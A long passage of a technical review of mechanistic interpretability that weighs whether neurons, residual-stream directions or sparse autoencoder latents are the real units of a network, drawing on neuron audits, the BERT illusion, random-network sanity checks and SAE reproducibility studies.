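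The framework leaves the choice of candidates to the researcher, so someone who considers only directions will conclude that the unit is a direction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore argue that the type of unit is itself a hypothesis, and recommend testing it against neighbouring levels. If one neuron seems to track a variable, researchers can check whether they can still decode the variable from the other neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, neuroscientists could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. If a pattern across many neurons seems important, researchers can check whether a few of those neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

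This is one of five principles, all of which rest on the warning that results depend on how researchers measure. Three of the others separate claims that researchers often run together:

- A network may represent information without using it.
- A component may affect behaviour without our knowing what it does.
- Knowing what each component does is different from knowing how the components depend on one another.

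The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider the choice of unit. The stable unit may be at a higher level than the one researchers started with. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can persist while the components that carry it out change, and that individual SAE latents can vary between training runs while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same.

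### Realism, real patterns and instrumentalism

Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for several explanations to fit equally well. Realists think at most one of them is correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) holds that a network that generalises contains a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. On this account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches both the network's output and its activations at every layer.

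They defend this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science, according to which a theory's successful predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. They apply it first to the network, whose success suggests that its representations correspond to something in the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network, which probably corresponds to what the network does if it correctly predicts the network's activations.

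The argument gives more support to the claim that there is something to discover than to the claim that only one account of it is correct. All 159 assignments in the XOR network correctly predicted the result of every swap, so predictive success is no basis for choosing between them. Requiring an explanation to match the activations at every layer is a stricter test, and it might eliminate some rivals, such as the NAND and NOR readings, which both ignore one of the neuron's three levels. But this test can't single out a set of coordinates for the residual stream, because an explanation and its rotated version predict the same activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, including how much precision the interpreter needs.

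The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of real patterns lies between realism and instrumentalism. For Dennett, a pattern is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of every detail and still allows good predictions. Descriptions at several levels can meet this standard at once. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) applies the idea to grammar in language models. Following Dennett, it notes that people believe the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. Probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief, yet attributing beliefs to people helps us predict what they do. Grammatical structures could be real in a language model in the same sense, without matching any single mechanism.

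On this account, the curve that Claude uses to count characters and the ten latents that cover it could both be real, although the curve is the more economical description. But the account doesn't make every description real. Matching an algorithm to a random network doesn't give a more economical description, because the map has to contain the algorithm. In principle, counting the map's complexity against the explanation could deal with Sutter and colleagues' problem. Researchers proposed similar corrections for probes, but never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

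Instrumentalists treat a decomposition as a tool and don't ask whether its parts are real. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Williams and colleagues, who hold a related view, criticise the search for "the One True Decomposition" and would judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. If one SAE latent for San Francisco becomes eleven in a larger dictionary, that is a defect only if there is a single correct list of features. But Williams and colleagues are not strict instrumentalists, because they regard mechanisms at different levels as equally real, as a cell and an organ are.

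Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the narrower point that identifiability concerns what the evidence can distinguish rather than what exists. They give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, whether researchers can distinguish two explanations of a network depends on the interventions available.

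The weakness of instrumentalism is that a decomposition can be useful on some prompts and fail on others. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the circuit was unreliable on others. An instrumentalist can demand tests on more kinds of prompt, but will find it harder to explain why one decomposition keeps working on new prompts and another doesn't. A realist would say the first decomposition is closer to what the network does.

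### The realist's reply

Realists can also respond that explanations tie only because the tests are too weak. In the two-pathway example, adding interventions on single components breaks the tie. If we set B to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The explanation that contains only A predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. The explanation that contains only B fails in the same way when we set A to 1. Only the explanation with both components gets every case right, and a preference for small circuits would have rejected it.

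Sometimes researchers have to intervene on several components at once. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice waiting to make a movement, in which activity in both halves of the brain predicted what the animal would do. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area on one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. These results suggested that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other. The redundancy was therefore part of the explanation, and researchers did not need to choose one side as the plan's true location.

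But stronger tests don't always leave a single explanation. The 159 assignments in the XOR network had already passed an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out, but their counts don't show how many explanations would meet these requirements. The two-pathway example is also unusually easy, because we know in advance which components to change. In a large network, which pathways can replace one another may depend on the input, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that finding the interventions that would separate them is an open problem.

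## How many jobs a neuron has

Much of the case for treating neurons as real functional units depends on whether a typical neuron has one job or several unrelated ones. Estimates of the share of neurons that people can make sense of have ranged from under 2% to about 90%. The studies used different networks and different tests, and on some of those tests random directions can do as well as neurons.

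### Neurons and random directions

If neurons are special, they should be easier to interpret than random directions in the same layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison in image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits. They collected the held-out images that most activated each neuron, and those whose activations had the largest dot product with each random direction. The top images for one neuron shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons, so they concluded that the layer's whole space carries the meaning and individual neurons have no special role.

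Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different test. They used images in which people had labelled the pixels with concepts such as "lamp", "wheel" or "striped". In these networks a unit is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image. For each unit, the team marked the 0.5% of positions with the highest activations and compared them with each concept's pixels:

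overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels either marked or labelled)

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. The team then randomly rotated the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, which they had trained to recognise scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Rotation preserved the information in the layer and only made it harder to interpret. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found a significant drop in a second network.

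The two tests can give different results because they use different criteria. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images that activated a direction most strongly and then decided what they had in common. Bau and colleagues chose the concepts in advance, used many more activations, and counted how many different concepts the whole layer covered. A random direction can easily pass the first test but fail the second. The second test is better evidence because the researchers couldn't adjust the concept to fit the images.

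But a detector in this sense may have other jobs. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,500, with 100 pixels in common. The overlap is 100/2,400, or just over 0.04, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 900 of the pixels it marks show something else. When a unit matched several concepts, the team kept only the best match. So the result shows that the unit axes are special in these networks, but it doesn't show that each unit has only one job.

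### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) suggests why random directions can look so meaningful. The researchers identified the sentences that most activated each of a set of "neurons" in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron did.

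The team then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how it had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of those that most activated a random direction, and 14% of sets chosen at random. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences are close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, which resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with that direction. The 2013 study may have had the same problem, since image networks also place similar images close together.

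The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not hidden units of an MLP layer. Those coordinates are not a privileged basis, so it isn't surprising that random directions did equally well. The study is therefore weak evidence against MLP neurons, but its warning about datasets applies to any unit that researchers describe from the examples that activate it most.

Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. The team divided sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the bands. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, but chance would almost never produce that.

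*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less of a concern for neurons that promote a particular next token, because they probably do so in any context. The text that most strongly activated the neurons it studied came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. This is a fairly weak test, and the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still seem simpler than it is if its strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

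### Selective neurons and important neurons

Even a neuron with one obvious job may not matter much to the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in three image networks favoured one class of image:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit with an average activation of 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured the damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective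 units didn't matter more than other units either.

This is good evidence that researchers shouldn't infer a neuron's importance from its selectivity for a class. It doesn't show that neurons with a clear job are unimportant, because many clear jobs aren't specific to one class. A curve detector helps to recognise cups, wheels and faces, so it would get a low score for class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues make the same point, noting that they did not measure selectivity for features.

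Redundancy is another problem, as it was with the six Llama neurons that handle "an". *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study in which removing single units made selectivity look unhelpful, while removing several together suggested it helped. Ablating a trained network also can't show whether the network needed selective units in order to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. In a follow-up, they found that less selective networks coped better with natural corruptions of images but worse with adversarial attacks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs. A single ablation in a finished network therefore can't measure the full value of a selective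 unit, which depends on the stage of training and the kind of test.

### Why the counts differ

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) was the first large audit of neurons in a language model. It used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 first wrote a short explanation of each neuron from the text that activated it most. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. Each explanation's score was mainly the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

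OpenAI reported that explanations for just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata, who started the project, now puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the team's most generous measure.

Even the good scores may have been too high. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron activated on all the text that fitted its explanation and on no other text, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. The explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal support.

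The team also searched for easily explained directions by repeatedly writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it better. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that in layer 10 these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The comparison favours directions because the search selected them, but not the neurons, for high scores. It still shows that a layer with few explainable neurons can contain explainable directions.

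Cammarata's 2026 estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. In the same audits, another 7% had two related jobs, and his team did not yet understand 2–4%. These figures look like a complete reversal, but the audits have little in common:

| Audit | Model | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons | one researcher scored whole neurons, including their weak activations | median of 0 out of 14 |
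| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | GPT-4 explained whole neurons and predicted their activations | about 1.7% interpretable |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | auditors judged each pole separately, with help from newer tools | about 90% with one main job |

Differences between the models could explain part of the change. Bills and colleagues found that different activation functions improved their scores, and Qwen3-32B uses gated neurons, which GPT-2 XL does not. Size seems an unlikely explanation, at least on the 2023 evidence, because the same procedure gave lower scores for larger models and later layers. Cammarata's estimate goes against that trend, which suggests that the measurement changed more than the networks did.

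Better tools probably account for much of the difference. In 2023, explanations scored higher when a more capable model wrote them or when GPT-4 revised them after looking for counterexamples, but GPT-4 still did worse than people. A low score could therefore mean that a neuron had many jobs, or only that GPT-4 had failed to identify its one job. Newer tools also have faults. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated jobs until his team noticed that it often fired when the next word was going to be "boat". The tool had missed this because it examined only the text before each activation.

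The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds most strongly to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to him. In smaller samples where he considered only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. Anthropic researchers had met the problem of weak activations with SoLU, an activation function intended to make neurons easier to interpret. It hurt performance until they added a normalisation step. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the work, quotes their later suspicion that this step helped partly by letting superposition back in through small activations. A neuron can therefore seem to have one job when only its strong activations are counted, even though its weak activations carry other information.

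The audits also use different definitions of one job. Bills and colleagues wanted a short explanation that predicts activations. Cammarata allows a main job with related offshoots, so a neuron that had generalized recursively from "diy" to "do it yourself" would pass his test but might fail theirs. Judging the poles separately also raises the share that count as having one job. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles meet that standard in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two jobs, one for each pole.

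The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore does not measure how much cleaner networks have become. Running the 2026 audit on GPT-2 XL would help separate the effect of the model from that of the method. Cammarata warns against relying on a single score for cleanliness, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

### From triggers to modes

Tigges and colleagues tried to make the question depend less on what a person considers related. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which a router sends each token to a few expert blocks and an additional shared expert processes every token.

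For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, removed the other 92.2%, and left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 beforehand, for example, the rise would reduce the probability of the correct next token by about 6% on a typical prediction. They report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

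Removing weak activations raises the average loss only slightly, which gives researchers a reason to concentrate on strong ones. Earlier researchers had mostly done so for convenience. But weak activations could still matter a great deal for a rare fact or an unusual request and hardly affect the average.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used its output. They grouped firings with similar connections into "modes". Two inputs that look unrelated to a reader belong to the same mode if the network handles them through the same connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the others. The exceptions usually had only a few modes. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare mode for tornadoes.

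This is a better definition of a job than "things that seem similar to the annotator", because it depends on what the network does with the neuron. Researchers still have to choose how similar two firings must be to count as one mode, and a loose rule will produce a single mode almost anywhere. For this reason, Tigges and colleagues include random directions, which are mixtures of neurons, as baselines. If these mixtures had as few modes as single neurons, the result would come from the clustering method rather than the neurons.

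The researchers next had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and describe them in ordinary language. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, the simulation undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
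- From the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a description can be too broad and still separate a neuron's activating passages from random ones. If a neuron fired only on Colorado, the description "American places" would do well because most random passages don't mention an American place, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on passages about Utah. A harder test would use text that is close to the description but doesn't activate the neuron. The BERT result raises a related concern, because a random direction whose top examples all come from one topic might also do well against random text.

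The simulation is a stronger test because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. Bills and colleagues proposed a similar score in 2023 but found that it took too much compute to use widely. The 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo, not of all the damage. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and that simulation could remove 8 of them, the descriptions would remove about 5.8. The result applies only to strong activations, so it depends on the earlier finding that weak ones matter little.

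The written examples show that the descriptions work on new text, which the BERT study's simple labels might not have done. They don't show that a description is complete, because a passage about Colorado could activate the neuron even if the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap counted how many concepts a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. In earlier audits, researchers had mostly counted the kinds of input that make a neuron fire. The "John" neuron, for example, has two unrelated triggers but makes the same contribution in both cases, so it has two jobs by the earlier measure and one by Shone and Dunlap's.

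Researchers read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time.

This rate of mixing is much lower than the old audits would suggest, but the two results are compatible. A neuron whose fixed output vector stands for one thing will add that thing however varied its triggers are. The figure also covers only what the lens can detect, so a neuron could add a readable word along with something the lens misses.

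Shone and Dunlap also address the objection that a direction's meaning changes from layer to layer. If it did, a description of what a neuron writes in layer 10 might be useless for understanding what layer 20 reads. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes neurons in different layers much easier to compare. It also gives some support to treating directions as functional units, because what keeps its meaning is a direction in the residual stream, which neurons in many layers can write to.

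On their account, facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. A model might recall a capital using one set of neurons for the country, another for the region and another for capital cities in general. A researcher could tell what each neuron represents but couldn't read the fact from any one of them.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a theoretical reason for results like these. Linsefors expects networks to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The stream also needs compression more, because it has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons.

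Linsefors cites the parameter decomposition of a small language model, in which fewer MLP parts were in use than there were MLP neurons. If the parts correspond to jobs, the network has enough neurons for each job to have its own. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the decomposition was trained to use few parts, and its developers saw signs that some parts had two unrelated jobs. If she is right, both camps are partly right, because neurons would be good units for describing what an MLP layer computes and directions would be good units for describing what the residual stream carries.

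### Scale, routing and the choice of text

All of the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues come from one model. Of the 23 models that inneratom-ai held to the same rise in loss, 17 were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons for every token. The pattern in Gemma 3, where larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, appeared in all four dense families:

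| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold while the share needed fell by less than half, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. "Sparse" can mean that most neurons are idle, or that few enough are active for a person to follow. The evidence for the first is much stronger than for the second.

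The headline figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they left the shared expert whole. inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. If all of these neurons are ranked together and the weakest are removed, the model needs 12% of them. That is still a small share, so the correction changes the size of the result more than its direction.

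The study's other objection is that neurons in experts look unusually selective only when tested on the tokens that the router sends them. A neuron counts as selective here if its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting tokens into similar groups, whether by the router or by another method, seems to create much of the apparent selectivity.

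Suppose a neuron would respond to both brackets in code and Welsh surnames, but its expert receives only code. It will look like a bracket neuron. Whether this counts against the neuron view is debatable. In normal use the neuron has one job, because the surnames never reach it. But that is partly because the router sends the surnames elsewhere, which a researcher who described the neuron alone would miss. The effect may be smaller in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, but inneratom-ai had not run the check on that model.

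Neither the share of active neurons nor the effect of the router directly tests Cammarata's claim about jobs. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token, and each could still have only one job. To test the 90% figure, inneratom-ai plans a separate study in which it will label neurons.

The warning from BERT returns in testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications. It argues that the main reason for studying a network's internals is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, including harmful behaviour. Descriptions based on ordinary text may predict ordinary behaviour well and fail exactly where researchers need them. The post asks what text Goodfire used, and lists kinds of text on which it would like to see the same tests:

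- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words and phrases
- rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

This objection is hard to dismiss because a sample of ordinary text is most likely to miss a neuron's rare jobs. If a neuron does a second job once in ten million tokens, a sample of one million tokens has about a 10% chance of including it. The ten-billion-token corpus reduces this risk for rare topics, but a new kind of jailbreak may not be in any corpus.

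Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with the originals and found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. This is some evidence that neurons keep their jobs when the model changes, but it doesn't cover unusual inputs. The natural test for those would be to write descriptions of the neurons from ordinary text and then, without changing the descriptions, measure how well they predict the same neurons' activations on the five kinds of text above, with random directions as the baseline.

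## Whether sparse autoencoder features come from the network or the autoencoder

A network's neurons exist before anyone analyses it, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder come from training a separate model on the network's activations. This training will produce a dictionary from almost any set of vectors, so an interpretable latent may reflect the network, the text that passed through it, or the autoencoder's loss function. To tell these apart, researchers have randomised the network or the autoencoder, retrained the autoencoder with new random seeds, and checked whether its latents break down into smaller parts.

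### SAEs on untrained networks

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others proposed a check for saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels supposedly driving a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and drew the maps again. If a map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the classifier learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to SAEs. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several untrained versions of them. Some untrained versions had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and others had the model's initial weights. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so that the same token never had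 the same vector twice.

A second language model wrote a description of each latent from text that activated it, then used only that description to predict whether the latent fires on highlighted tokens in other text. The scores for trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and randomised models about equally well.

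The latents did differ in how many different tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here pᵢ is the share of a latent's activation that falls on token i. A latent that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because many latents fired on only one or a few tokens.

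This helps to explain the high scores. Even a random network gives the token "Paris" a recognisable vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for it, and the description "the word Paris" then predicts the latent almost perfectly. The latent corresponds to something in the residual stream, but the network didn't need any training to produce it.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks have activations that suit SAEs. The input may already be a sparse sum of features, and a random network may preserve that structure. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives:

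Wx = (WD)z

The feature values stay the same, and only their directions change. Alternatively, random networks may make activations sparser than their inputs. When the researchers passed structureless Gaussian noise through a small random MLP, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as when the input was a sum of sparse features. The experiments don't settle which explanation matters more for transformers, so it remains unclear whether the latents mainly reflect the text, as the first explanation implies, or the architecture, as the second does.

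Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network than in a randomly initialized one. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays the response of several interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated explanation procedure. That seems right, because the procedure gives full marks to a latent that responds to a single word. This is a better reason to distrust the score than to distrust the latents.

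### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network and randomised the autoencoder. Before that, they tested ordinary SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so they could in principle have learned the features exactly.

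The team tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch instead of to each input, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched the direction of any of its latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of data points and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four autoencoder designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

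Explained variance can be high when recovery is low because it mostly depends on common features. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity. The SAEs recovered almost only these common features, so their dictionaries were seriously incomplete but not arbitrary. In the simpler version, most designs found almost none of the features despite good reconstruction, but TopK succeeded, which shows that the features were recoverable. The data were also artificial in one important respect, since every feature occurred independently of the others.

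For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when and how strongly each latent fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.
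- **Soft-frozen decoder:** training can adjust the directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The best frozen version scored almost as well as the ordinary SAE, which suggests that high scores don't require the right latents. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, which measures how well a single latent detects a concept such as a profession. For causal editing, it scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

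These comparisons use whichever frozen version did best on each measure. No single version did so well on all of them, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs in Gemma's layer 12 show:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

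The editing score is the average of two rates, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5. The frozen decoder improved on that baseline by only about a quarter as much as the ordinary SAE did. In Gemma's layer 19 and in Llama, even ordinary SAEs scored just 0.51–0.53, so the small gaps there are not informative. On sparse probing, where guessing also scores 0.5, the frozen decoder kept most of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 random directions will separate almost any concept fairly well by chance.

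The soft-frozen version does best overall, but its directions are far from random by the end of training. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees:

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Here r is the random starting direction and u is any perpendicular direction, which can be set freely during training. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature. Training can raise this to about 0.6 by pointing u at the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent starting within 37 degrees of a given feature is practically zero, so soft-frozen latents almost certainly cannot match features closely, though they can still point roughly towards them. Under a much tighter limit of 0.95, the learned part has a length of 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.68.

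The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can pass the standard tests without accurate directions, but not that ordinary SAEs learn inaccurate ones. The network itself was always trained, so a random direction could still pick up structure that the network had learned. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and say that an architecture that clearly beat the frozen versions would provide stronger evidence of real features.

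Defenders of SAEs can reply that the features may be good even if the tests are weak, and there is independent evidence that the tests are weak. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the standard evaluations five times on the same SAE. For sparse probing with one latent, differences below 0.035 between single runs were within the noise. Korznikov and colleagues' gap between the best frozen version and the ordinary SAE was 0.03. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the measure is still too coarse to show that the two are equal. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004. Scores on two of the other standard measures got worse as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin recommends abandoning those measures.

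More demanding tests can separate learned latents from random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, used half of the trials to find the latent and the random direction that best detected each of a large set of trial attributes, then scored them on the other half. The score was F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct. SAE latents averaged 0.40 and random directions 0.22. Latents scored above 0.5 on 58 attributes, compared with 19 for random directions. When the researchers combined many latents to predict whether a trial would be completed, the latents' advantage over random directions was only 1.8 percentage points, within the margin of error. A classifier that can combine many directions doesn't need any one of them to match a concept, so the combined test is poorly suited to judging individual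 latents.

### Retraining the autoencoder

If latents belong to the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

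Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP layer of a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were compared. With nine, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. Larger SAEs overlapped less, whereas one would expect them to overlap more if SAEs were converging on a complete list of features.

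Latents without a partner in the other SAE were harder to explain on average, but some had very good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was paired with was only 0.10. A good description therefore does not guarantee that a latent will appear in another SAE.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of the features a model uses. That may be enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to steer a model towards French needs only one latent that works, even if another SAE would have produced a different one. But some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model so that they could check, for instance, that it would never lie. For that purpose, it is a serious problem if each run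 misses features that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents fail to return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and calculated a reappearance rate for every latent in a chosen SAE:

p = (number of other SAEs with a matching latent) / 95

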